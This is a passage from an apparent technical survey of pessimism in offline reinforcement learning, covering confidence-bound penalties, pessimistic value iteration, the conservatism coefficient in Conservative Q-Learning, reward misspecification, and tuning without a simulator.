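$$\mu_j\;\ge\;\hat\mu_j-b_j\;\ge\;\hat\mu_i-b_i\;\ge\;\mu_i-2b_i .$$

The rule therefore loses at most $2b_i$ relative to option $i$, however little data there is on the other options. In the example with $c=2.72$, the loss relative to A is at most 0.17. For plain maximization the limit is $b_A+b_B$, or about 2.0, because it also depends on the error in B.

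The difference grows with the number of poorly covered options. If we add a hundred more, each with two observations and a true value of 0, the highest of their estimates averages about 1.8, so plain maximization almost always picks one of them. The limit on the pessimistic rule's loss relative to A rises only to 0.25, because $c$ grows with the logarithm of $k$. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real problems resemble this example, with many bad policies, few good ones, and little data on most of them.

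They extend the bound to whole policies and add a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the fraction of the penalty applied. If $u_\pi$ is the uncertainty about the value of policy $\pi$ and $u_{\max}$ the largest uncertainty about any policy, the loss is at most

$$\min_\pi\Bigl(\bigl[V^{*}-V^{\pi}\bigr]+(1+\alpha)\,u_\pi\Bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\max}.$$

Buckman and colleagues write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes, but their bound can't be used to find it. Since $u_\pi$ never exceeds $u_{\max}$, the bound never increases as $\alpha$ rises, so it is always lowest at $\alpha=1$. An intermediate value can still give better actual performance.

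The experiments used a gridworld, a small maze-like test problem, and four simplified Atari games with 500,000 recorded transitions each. In the games, plain maximization did well when the data came from varied, random behavior and badly when they came from a near-optimal policy. The pessimistic method matched the near-optimal policy and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied, except in Freeway, where it barely beat imitation although plain maximization came close to the optimum on some datasets.

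They had no usable estimate of uncertainty for neural networks, so in the games they used a cruder penalty for departing from the policy that produced the data. They place Conservative Q-Learning, the subject of the next section, in the same family. With their version of this penalty, the method becomes pure imitation when $\alpha$ is at least $1-\gamma$, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the useful values of $\alpha$ lie between 0 and 0.01. The penalty also remains when unlimited data have removed the uncertainty.

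### Pessimistic value iteration

In a sequence of decisions, an overestimate at a late step feeds into the estimates for all earlier ones. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate two sources of loss. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the error along the path of the optimal policy, and no method can remove it. *Spurious correlation* arises because the learner picks its policy using the same data that contain the errors. This is the optimizer's curse again, and pessimism can remove it.

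Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\widehat{\mathbb E}\bigl[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\bigr]-\Gamma_h(s,a),$$

raises any negative result to 0, and caps the rest at the largest reward still obtainable. The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, whose score becomes $\hat V_h(s)$ for the step before. If the penalty $\Gamma_h$ exceeds the estimation error everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with that probability the policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the optimal policy would meet on its own path. This is the bandit result $2b_i$, added up over the steps.

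The penalty has a multiplier that plays the role of $c$. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, and a dataset of $K$ trajectories, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$c=c_0\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\delta)}$$

is large enough. The factor $H$ reflects the size of the values being estimated, and the logarithm comes from making the bound hold everywhere at once. They note that splitting the data into separate samples would reduce the factor $d$. About $c_0$, the theorem specifies only that it is a positive absolute constant.

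Suppose a problem has 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, $d=40$ and $\Gamma=c/\sqrt{n+1}$ for a pair seen $n$ times at that step. If $c_0=1$, the multiplier $c$ is about 1,630. A pair can be seen at most 1,000 times at each step, so the penalty is at least 51, while the total reward can't exceed 10. Every estimate is then cut to 0 and the algorithm ranks all actions equally, so the theorem, though still true, guarantees nothing for this problem.

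Sharper analysis helps a great deal. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of $C H\ln(HSA/\delta)/\sqrt n$ for problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. With $C=1$ this is 2.8 for the best-covered pair in the same problem, 18 times smaller. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call even penalties of this type, proportional to $H/\sqrt n$, overly pessimistic. They recommend one that uses the estimated variance of the outcome:

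$$\Gamma\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{n}}+\frac{H}{n}.$$

Leaving out constants and logarithms, with $H=10$, $n=1{,}000$ and a variance of 1, the penalty is 0.04, compared with 0.32 under the older formulas. In a deterministic problem it falls to 0.01. A large share of the pessimism in the older formulas came from assuming the noisiest possible outcomes, and designers can check that assumption against their own data.

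### Data coverage

These guarantees depend on *data coverage*, the extent to which the dataset contains the states and actions that matter. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, measure it for a single choice by the coverage ratio

$$C(\pi;\pi_B)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_B(a)},$$

where $\pi_B$ is the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ the one the learner hopes to match. In the two-option example, $\pi_B$ took A in 1,000 of 1,002 cases. The ratio is 1.002 for always choosing A and 501 for always choosing B.

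Yin and colleagues compare two assumptions about data coverage in sequential problems. Under uniform coverage, the data policy reaches every attainable state-action pair with some minimum probability. Plain maximization then achieves the best possible worst-case rate, so pessimism is unnecessary when someone has deliberately tried every such pair. Under single-policy coverage, the data need only include the pairs that one optimal policy visits. This assumption is far easier to meet, since a set of expert demonstrations may satisfy it, but the methods that reach the best rate under it are pessimistic.

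### The minimax dispute

Jin and colleagues call their method *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other method has a substantially smaller loss on its own worst problem. (For them "substantially" allows for factors of $d$ and $H$.) Xiao and colleagues showed that in bandit problems this distinction is much less exclusive than it sounds. For true means between 0 and 1, they prove that every value of the multiplier from $-\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ to $+\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ has a worst-case loss of at most

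$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}},$$

with $\delta$ set by a formula that depends on the data counts. No rule at all can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal in this sense.

The example shows why, because choosing A loses 0.5 if B is truly worth 1, and choosing B loses 0.5 if B is truly worth 0. Each rule has a bad case, and a worst-case criterion compares rules only by their bad cases. The bound depends only on the option with the least data. With two options, it stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until that option has about 210 observations.

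Comparing rules problem by problem doesn't determine how much pessimism is best either. Xiao and colleagues construct pairs of mirror-image problems, with the better option well covered by the data in one and poorly covered in the other. A rule that leans toward the well-covered option does very well on the first and very badly on the second. So for every rule there is some problem on which it loses many times more than another reasonable rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

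The argument for pessimism uses a different standard of comparison. Xiao and colleagues themselves divide each rule's loss by the error that even an analyst who knew which option was best could not avoid when estimating its value. By this measure the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes a similar point without requiring the data to cover the best option well. A pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if a better policy exists outside the data.

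This standard does not penalize a rule for missing a good option that the data barely include. That is reasonable where nobody could have identified the option, but it assumes the preference for well-covered options that the argument was meant to justify. Gabbianelli and colleagues conclude that pessimism "may not necessarily play a special role in offline optimization", though it remains effective for guarantees of this kind.

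A less circular argument for pessimism is that situations favoring optimism are rare. Suppose 5 of 10 options have abundant data and the rest have one observation each. Xiao and colleagues' bound for the optimistic rule matches their bound for the pessimistic rule only if the five well-covered options are the five worst. If coverage is random, the chance of that is 1 in 252. In their simulations, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the two-option problems, and pessimism's share approached 100% as the number of options grew.

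Real coverage isn't random, because people mostly record what they choose to do. If they choose well, the case for pessimism is even stronger, and a simpler rule may work too. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) includes a bandit result in which picking the most-played option achieves a better rate than the lower confidence bound when the best option makes up most of the data. But if habit has kept a better treatment out of the records, both rules will keep choosing the usual one.

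### Regret under a posterior

A Bayesian who trusts the prior would set the pessimism multiplier to zero. Shrinkage already corrects the estimates, so choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate gives the lowest average loss.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) shows that the objection still applies when designers care about bad outcomes as well as averages. The paper's goal is to minimize the level that regret will stay below with probability $1-\delta$. Passing over an uncertain option causes large regret if that option turns out to be very good.

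In the two-option example, take a flat prior, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\delta=0.05$.

| Option | Value exceeded with 95% probability | Regret not exceeded with 95% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| B | −0.26 | 0.76 |

A and B are both cautious choices. A designer who wants a guaranteed level of reward should choose A, and one who wants to limit regret should choose B.

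Petrik and colleagues build a family of problems in which the gap can be arbitrarily large. The rule scores each option by its posterior mean minus $c$ standard deviations. One option is known to be worth 0, and each of the others has a posterior mean of $c\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. All the options therefore score 0, and the rule picks the safe one. With ten options and $\delta=0.1$, the safe option has a regret of $(c+2.27)\sigma$ and any uncertain option has a regret of about $2.9\sigma$, so the rule does worse than plain maximization once $c$ exceeds roughly 0.7. At $c=2$ the rule still picks the safe option, even though each uncertain option has a 98% chance of being better.

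One paper compares its method with a published algorithm that sets the pessimism multiplier to $c=\sqrt{5d\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is 10.7 for ten features. In the paper's simulations, this algorithm did worse than plain maximization, and the paper found no other multiplier that did better than plain maximization. The paper's own method, which chooses randomly among several options to limit regret, did best overall.

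The simulations used the correct prior by construction, which removes one of the main reasons for pessimism. Petrik and colleagues also grant that lower confidence bounds are right for designers who want to maximize a guaranteed level of reward, as under the percentile criterion. A hospital that must not do worse than its present care probably has that aim, while a company choosing which advertisement to show probably wants to minimize regret or maximize average value.

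### Pessimism combined with a KL penalty

Researchers have recently studied whether pessimism is still necessary when the objective already contains a KL penalty. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study Q-learning, which updates its value estimates one recorded transition at a time. Their first algorithm has only the KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, and their second also subtracts a pessimistic term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

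For both algorithms, the data needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grow as $1/\varepsilon$, where ordinary offline learning needs $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the tolerated loss then takes twice the data instead of four times. So pessimism isn't necessary for the faster rate. But without it, the bound on the data needed also contains the factor

$$e^{H(H+1)/\beta}.$$

For ten steps this is about 60,000 at $\beta=10$ and about $6\times10^{47}$ at $\beta=1$. The pessimistic algorithm's bound has no such factor.

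The factor arises because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, so an error in $Q$ changes the probabilities exponentially. The proof for the first algorithm has to compare the learned policy with the optimal one at every step, and the possible discrepancies multiply. In the second algorithm, every estimate lies below the true value with high probability, so the proof can bound the errors along the optimal policy's path without that comparison.

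Designers could also shrink the factor by increasing $\beta$. At $\beta=110$ it is only 2.7, but differences in value can then change the relative probabilities of any two actions by at most 10%. Hao and colleagues point out that the reference policy may then be good enough without any data.

Their exponential factor is part of an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that learning without pessimism needs that much data. They cite work that uses the structure of certain two-player games to avoid the factor without pessimism. The faster rate also applies to the KL-penalized objective, which differs from the true objective by design.

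More pessimism can also be harmful by itself. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) considers policies that must act in states absent from the dataset, where a neural network has to extrapolate its penalties as well as its values. In a symmetrical one-step problem constructed for the proof, some finite level of pessimism makes the policy suboptimal in at least one new state with high probability, and the loss has no upper limit as the rewards grow. The conclusion is that where the penalty falls matters more than the amount of pessimism.

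### Which constants designers can use

Some of these formulas contain only quantities a designer knows or can choose. For the others, the table sets the unspecified constant to 1 and uses the problem with 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 1,000 trajectories.

| Source | Penalty | Usable as it stands? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues | $\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}/\sqrt n$ | Yes, given the noise level and $\delta$ |
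| Petrik and colleagues, for a guaranteed reward | 1.64 posterior standard deviations at $\delta=0.05$ | Yes, given a prior |
| Jin and colleagues | $1{,}630\,c_0/\sqrt{n+1}$ | No, $c_0$ unspecified |
| *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* | $90\,C/\sqrt n$ | No, $C$ unspecified |
| Hao and colleagues, first step | $450\,c_b/\sqrt n$ | No, $c_b$ only "sufficiently large" |

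Gabbianelli and colleagues provide another usable constant, for a learner that repeatedly chooses among $k$ actions but observes only the rewards of another policy's actions. A standard estimator divides each observed reward by $\pi_B(a)$, the probability that the other policy takes the action that produced it. Gabbianelli and colleagues instead divide by $\pi_B(a)+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this lowers the average estimate by 43% for an action taken 1% of the time and by 1.5% for one taken half the time. The correction is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero raises the estimate.

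The sequential formulas are still useful for setting relative penalties. A state-action pair seen 100 times should have about ten times the penalty of one seen 10,000 times, whatever the constant. Chen and colleagues stress that the convergence and efficiency of pessimistic Q-learning depend heavily on the penalty and the learning rate. Choosing the overall scale by trial would mean running each candidate policy and comparing the results, which the offline setting does not allow, as Buckman and colleagues point out.

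## The conservatism coefficient in Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a popular offline method for problems with too many states to count, such as controlling a simulated robot. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou et al., 2020) introduced its penalty, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. The penalty compares how much a policy favors an action with how common that action is in the data, and the conservatism coefficient $\alpha$ sets its strength. The paper's theory gives only a minimum for $\alpha$. Researchers usually tune $\alpha$ by running trained policies in a simulator, which most people with a fixed dataset don't have.

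### The loss and the added term

A Q-function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. In ordinary value learning, a neural network learns this function from recorded transitions. If action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the training target is

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\bigl[Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\bigr],$$

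and training minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(Q(s,a)-y)^2$ over the dataset. The policy then shifts toward actions with higher estimates, and the process repeats.

The next action $a'$ comes from the learned policy, so nobody may ever have taken it in $s'$, in which case the network's estimate for it is a guess. The optimizer's curse applies to these guesses, and each new round of targets passes the errors on to earlier states.

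On three datasets from a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues tried a common safeguard against overestimation, which is to train between 2 and 20 Q-functions and use the lowest estimate. The predicted values still exceeded the policies' true values by about 2,500 to 26 trillion. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43.

CQL minimizes the ordinary loss plus one more term:

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\mu}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\text{data}}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr].$$

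The distribution $\mu$ puts most of its probability on actions that the policy favors. Minimizing the first average lowers the values of those actions. The second average is subtracted, so minimization raises the values of actions in the data. In the main version of CQL, $\mu(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the first average becomes $\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smoothed version of the highest value in the state.

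### How much each value changes

If the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the minimum has a simple form. Write $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the action probabilities in the data. The part of the loss that involves one entry is $\alpha(\mu-\pi_{\text{data}})Q+\tfrac12\pi_{\text{data}}(Q-y)^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

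Here is an example with three actions:

| Action | Probability in the data | Probability under $\mu$ | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | $-49\alpha$ |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | $+\alpha$ |

The average value under $\mu$ falls by $24.5\alpha$, while the average under the data policy stays the same. Action C ends up above its target, so CQL doesn't guarantee that every estimate is low. As B's value falls, $\mu$ puts less weight on B in the next round, so the penalty on B shrinks.

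Kumar and colleagues also tested a version without the term that raises the values of actions in the data. This version subtracts an extra $\alpha$ from the value of every action at every step, which adds up to $100\alpha$ at a discount factor of 0.99. Its predictions on the hopping-robot datasets were too low by 23 to 157. On one of these datasets, the average return fell from 1,866 to 1,028.

CQL's penalty, like the cruder one that Buckman and colleagues used, does not go away with more data, because it depends only on a ratio of probabilities. Suppose the data contain a million visits to a state, and action B was taken in 10,000 of them. A lower confidence bound would subtract very little from B's value, but CQL still subtracts $49\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of times the action appears, so that it fades as data accumulate.

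### The lower-bound theorem

The main theorem concerns the average estimated value of a policy's own actions, $\hat V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s,a)]$. If $\mu=\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this average is no higher than the policy's true value in every state in the dataset, provided that

$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right)\right]^{-1}\right\}.$$

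Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The constant $C$ grows with the noise in rewards and transitions and with the confidence required. The sum in square brackets measures how far the policy has moved from the data. It is 24.5 in the example above.

The table shows the smallest sufficient $\alpha$ for two policies, with $C=1$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, if every state looks the same.

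| Policy | Sum in brackets | 10,000 visits per state | 1 visit per state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above, far from the data | 24.5 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| Probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, where the data have 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 25 | 2,500 |

The policy closer to the data needs the larger $\alpha$ because its penalty is tiny but must still cancel the sampling errors in its values. The required $\alpha$ grows without limit as the policy approaches the data policy, and the state that needs the largest $\alpha$ sets it for the whole problem. For a robot with continuous joint angles, almost every recorded state occurs only once, so the last column applies. Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

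The theorem sets no maximum for $\alpha$. Another of their results helps show what too high a value costs. It proves that the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximizes

$$\text{estimated return}-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{average of the bracketed sum over the states visited}).$$

Suppose doctors gave 90% of patients the usual treatment (value 0) and the other 10% a better one (value 1). This is a single choice, so $\gamma=0$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the best policy under the formula always gives the better treatment. At $\alpha=0.5$, it gives it to 19% of patients, and at $\alpha=5$ to only 10.9%, close to the doctors' own 10%.

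If the better treatment were worth 10 instead of 1, $\alpha=5$ would give 19%. The coefficient has the same units as the rewards, so a value that suits one task may not suit another with a different reward scale.

Setting $\alpha$ too high can also make later learning harder. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that designers increasingly treat an offline policy as a starting point for further training. If offline training pushes an action's probability close to zero, the policy rarely tries that action afterwards, even if a few trials would show it to be good. They recommend keeping such actions available when the policy will go on learning, but this doesn't apply to a policy that has to work unchanged from the first day.

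### Setting α through a threshold

Kumar and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts $\alpha$ during training. The designers choose a threshold $\tau$ for the gap between the smoothed highest value and the average value of the recorded actions:

$$\min_Q\;\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{data}}\Bigl[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr]-\tau\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\bigl[(Q-y)^2\bigr].$$

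The coefficient $\alpha$ rises when the gap is above $\tau$, which increases the penalty, and falls toward zero when the gap is below $\tau$. Setting a lower $\tau$ therefore makes the method more pessimistic.

Some thresholds are impossible to meet because, with a finite number of actions, the gap can't be smaller than the entropy of the data policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. For four equally common actions the entropy is $\ln 4\approx1.39$, so no Q-function can meet a threshold of $\tau=1$, and $\alpha$ keeps rising throughout training.

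Kumar and colleagues saw similar behavior in their robot experiments, where they tried thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. At $\tau=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes reached the millions and the predicted values fell as low as about −1 million. On the robotic hand and kitchen robot arm tasks, which had human demonstrations, $\tau=10$ was too loose and in several cases the predictions diverged to more than +1 million, so they used $\tau=5$. On simulated walking and running tasks, both 5 and 10 gave stable predictions, and they used 10.

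The adjustable version beat a fixed $\alpha$ of 5 on all eight tasks in the comparison. The difference was largest in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. In one medium-sized maze, the average return was 0.53 with the threshold and 0.21 with the fixed coefficient. In one large maze, the returns were 0.15 and 0.02, respectively. The comparison included only one fixed value, so the threshold may have done better simply because 5 was a poor choice for the mazes.

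Each Atari experiment used one fixed coefficient for all games, with $\alpha=1$ for 10% of the recorded play and $\alpha=4$ for 1%. This increase agrees in direction with the theorem, which requires $\alpha$ to be $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as large for a tenth of the data.

### Tuning by simulator

Kumar and colleagues write that they chose $\tau$ from the predicted values on the dataset, without running any policy. Those values are enough to reject a threshold that sends the predictions to a million, but not to determine which of two stable thresholds would give the better policy. They compared the fixed and adjustable versions of $\alpha$ by the policies' returns, which requires a simulator but is easier than choosing from logged data alone.

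To tune CQL in a simulator, researchers train a policy with each of many settings, run every policy in the simulated task, and keep the settings that earn the most true reward. The best score shows what CQL can achieve when researchers can measure true reward during tuning. That score may be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

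Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, did this on a very large scale, training 162,864 policies with ten algorithms and nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of their 114 datasets came from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks, in which a policy sets quantities such as the force at each joint of a robot. They tried around 200 combinations of settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, and ran each trained policy 100 times in the simulator. For CQL in continuous control, they searched penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 and thresholds from −1 to 20.

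Omi and colleagues found that the threshold $\tau$ influenced CQL's continuous-control scores more than any of the other nine settings they searched. Designers who use the adjustable version therefore still have to choose a pessimism level, but they set it through $\tau$ instead of $\alpha$. On Atari, where Omi and colleagues searched $\alpha$ directly between 0.1 and 2, the learning rate had 56% of the measured influence and $\alpha$ only 12%.

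These figures may understate the effect of pessimism. Omi and colleagues measured influence by the rank correlation between a setting and the score, which is strong when scores mostly rise or mostly fall as the setting increases. If too little and too much pessimism both lower the score, the two effects partly cancel and the correlation can be close to zero.

CQL came last of the ten algorithms in continuous control and third of five on Atari. Its continuous-control results varied greatly between tasks. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random behavior and 1 is the average performance of the policy that produced the data. CQL scored 1.24 on one dataset for the hopping robot, about the same as most of the other algorithms, but only 0.18 on a comparable dataset for a two-legged walking robot, where most of the others scored above 1. In the simplest ant maze it scored 0.01. Kumar and colleagues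 had reported 74 out of 100 for a maze of the same design, though with an older version of the dataset.

Omi and colleagues checked two possible explanations for CQL's low ranking. The original CQL code gave results comparable to theirs on the same datasets, so a programming error is unlikely. Their scoring method could also have put CQL at a disadvantage, because it averaged the best quarter of all settings, and an algorithm that works only within a narrow range does badly on that measure. But the overall ranking of the algorithms hardly changed when they retrained one strong combination of settings for each dataset with five new random seeds.

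Across all the algorithms, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% when outlying settings are excluded. Researchers commonly repeat an experiment with several seeds and report the spread, but if they chose $\alpha$ badly, that spread leaves out the larger source of variation. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

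### Defaults from other tasks

Designers without a simulator for their own problem can borrow settings from problems that have one. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of configurations on each of many tasks, pooled them, and used the median value of each setting as a new default. They tested these defaults with six algorithms, including CQL, on 25 environments left out of the calculation.

| Settings | Typical score | Average shortfall from 1 |
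| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults of the software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Medians from other tasks | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning in the simulator | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The typical score is the average of the middle half of the results. By either measure, using the medians gave half the improvement of full tuning, without any runs on the new task. The figures pool all six algorithms, so CQL alone may have gained more or less. The new tasks also came from the same benchmark collection as the old ones, whereas a hospital would be borrowing from tasks much less like its own, with rewards on a different scale.

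Another option is to make the method less sensitive to $\alpha$. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) cites three earlier studies for the claim that CQL's performance depends heavily on $\alpha$. Kim and Oh's version changes the training target so that it follows the recorded actions for several steps before relying on the learned policy's choices. The resulting values are those of a mixture of the data policy and the learned policy. They need less correction, and Kim and Oh report that the method works over a wide range of $\alpha$.

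However, the mixture has its own weight, and a higher weight on the data policy keeps the estimates closer to recorded behavior. That weight is therefore a second pessimism level. Kim and Oh write that a carefully chosen weight reduces the excess pessimism, so designers still have to tune it.

### Training on the wrong reward

Penalties like CQL's guard against errors in estimated values. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can also compensate for a reward that is simply wrong. They kept the recorded states and actions of standard datasets and replaced the rewards in three ways:

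- zero for every transition
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every transition
- the true reward with its sign reversed

They then trained policies on the altered data and measured how much true reward these earned. In their main example, a one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as possible without falling, and the policies are trained with a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did significantly better than both the policy that had collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward. The policies trained on the wrong rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the three wrong rewards encourages this. Li and colleagues report the same kind of effect for five algorithms, including CQL, across dozens of datasets from two benchmarks.

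Li and colleagues explain it with a small grid world that contains a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recording stopped when a trajectory touched the lava, while trajectories that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. They trained a policy with pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues from the previous section, which gives the lowest possible value to whatever the data don't cover. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached the key, while a policy that imitated the data failed to reach it.

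The policy avoids the lava, even though the reversed reward makes it worth +1, because the penalty for leaving the data outweighs the mistaken reward. If ten steps remain and each step without data counts as −1, touching the lava earns 1 for one step and −1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8. Spending all ten steps on well-recorded ground with a reward of 0 earns 0.

Li and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it is given, subject to the constraint that the policy stays within the data over the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. They don't name CQL among the algorithms the proof covers, but CQL showed the effect in the experiments.

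Staying within the data leads to good behavior only if the data have a *positive bias*. The bias is strong if even the worst of the policies that do nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward while staying within the data loses little true reward. Many datasets have this bias because people stop recording after a failure, or let only competent operators collect data. On the hopping task, a policy that must stay within the data can't fall over, and most of the ways to stay upright in the data also involve moving forward.

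### Limits of the protection

Pessimism and the data together can therefore protect against a wrong objective, at least under these conditions. The wrong reward contributed nothing useful in these experiments. Information about what people wanted came from what they chose to record, and the penalty kept the policy close to those records. Raising $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to them but adds no information about the true objective.

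So the protection depends on how good the records are. Li and colleagues warn that data can also have a negative bias, in which case even the correct reward won't produce the right behavior. The case from the previous section, where habit kept a better treatment out of the records, is an example.

Broader data can weaken the protection too. If the hopping-robot dataset also contained many hours of standing still, a policy could stay within the data without moving. A zero reward would then not favor hopping forward over standing still, and a reversed reward would favor standing still. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data improves the best policy that can be learned from the true reward, but can also make the result more sensitive to reward errors. The bandit guarantees in the previous section improved with more data on every option only because the rewards were assumed to be correct.

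Even where the protection works, it takes away most of the designers' control over what the policy does. If training produces the same policy whether the reward is right, zero or reversed, they can't improve it by specifying the reward better, though it may still be a good policy.

This also affects how to interpret tuning $\alpha$ in a simulator. On a dataset with a strong positive bias, a high $\alpha$ can earn a good score because the recorded behavior was good, even if the value estimates are poor. The Atari results of Omi and colleagues fit this explanation. A single well-trained policy produced all the data for each game, and the top two methods, both forms of imitation, outperformed CQL. The best method used rewards only to filter out weaker trajectories, and the second ignored rewards. An $\alpha$ that does well on such data could be far too high for a dataset from less competent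 operators.

Li and colleagues suggest training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the reward's contribution from the data's. The scores of policies trained on wrong rewards then measure the data's bias. Researchers have to run the policies and add up the true rewards to compute these scores, so this check also depends on the simulator.

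## Choosing the conservatism level without a simulator

People learn policies from recorded data because trying out policies is expensive or dangerous, so tuning α by trying out the resulting policies defeats the purpose. A hospital that tests fifty policies on patients to find the best α exposes those patients to the risks it wanted to avoid. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid this problem and report results for the best settings.

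*Offline hyperparameter selection* means choosing among trained policies using only the dataset. Existing methods can often separate good policies from useless ones, but all depend on a setting or an assumption that can't be confirmed from the dataset.

The simplest method is to keep the policy with the highest value estimate from its own training. This fails when the candidates differ in $\alpha$, because the penalty lowers the estimates. Suppose training with $\alpha=0$ gives a policy with an estimated value of 900 and a true value of 100, while training with $\alpha=5$ gives one with an estimated value of 280 and a true value of 300. The method then selects the $\alpha=0$ policy. In general, it favors the least pessimistic candidate, which is the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies.

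### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) discards the estimates from training and computes a new one for each candidate policy $\pi$:

1. Start with a fresh Q-function, usually a neural network.
2. For each recorded transition, compute the usual training target $r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]$, with the candidate choosing the next action $a'$.
3. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to the targets, then repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
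4. Average $Q$ over the recorded starting states, using the candidate's own actions.

The policy stays fixed throughout, so it can't shift toward actions that the new Q-function overestimates. All candidates also get the same treatment, whatever α they were trained with.

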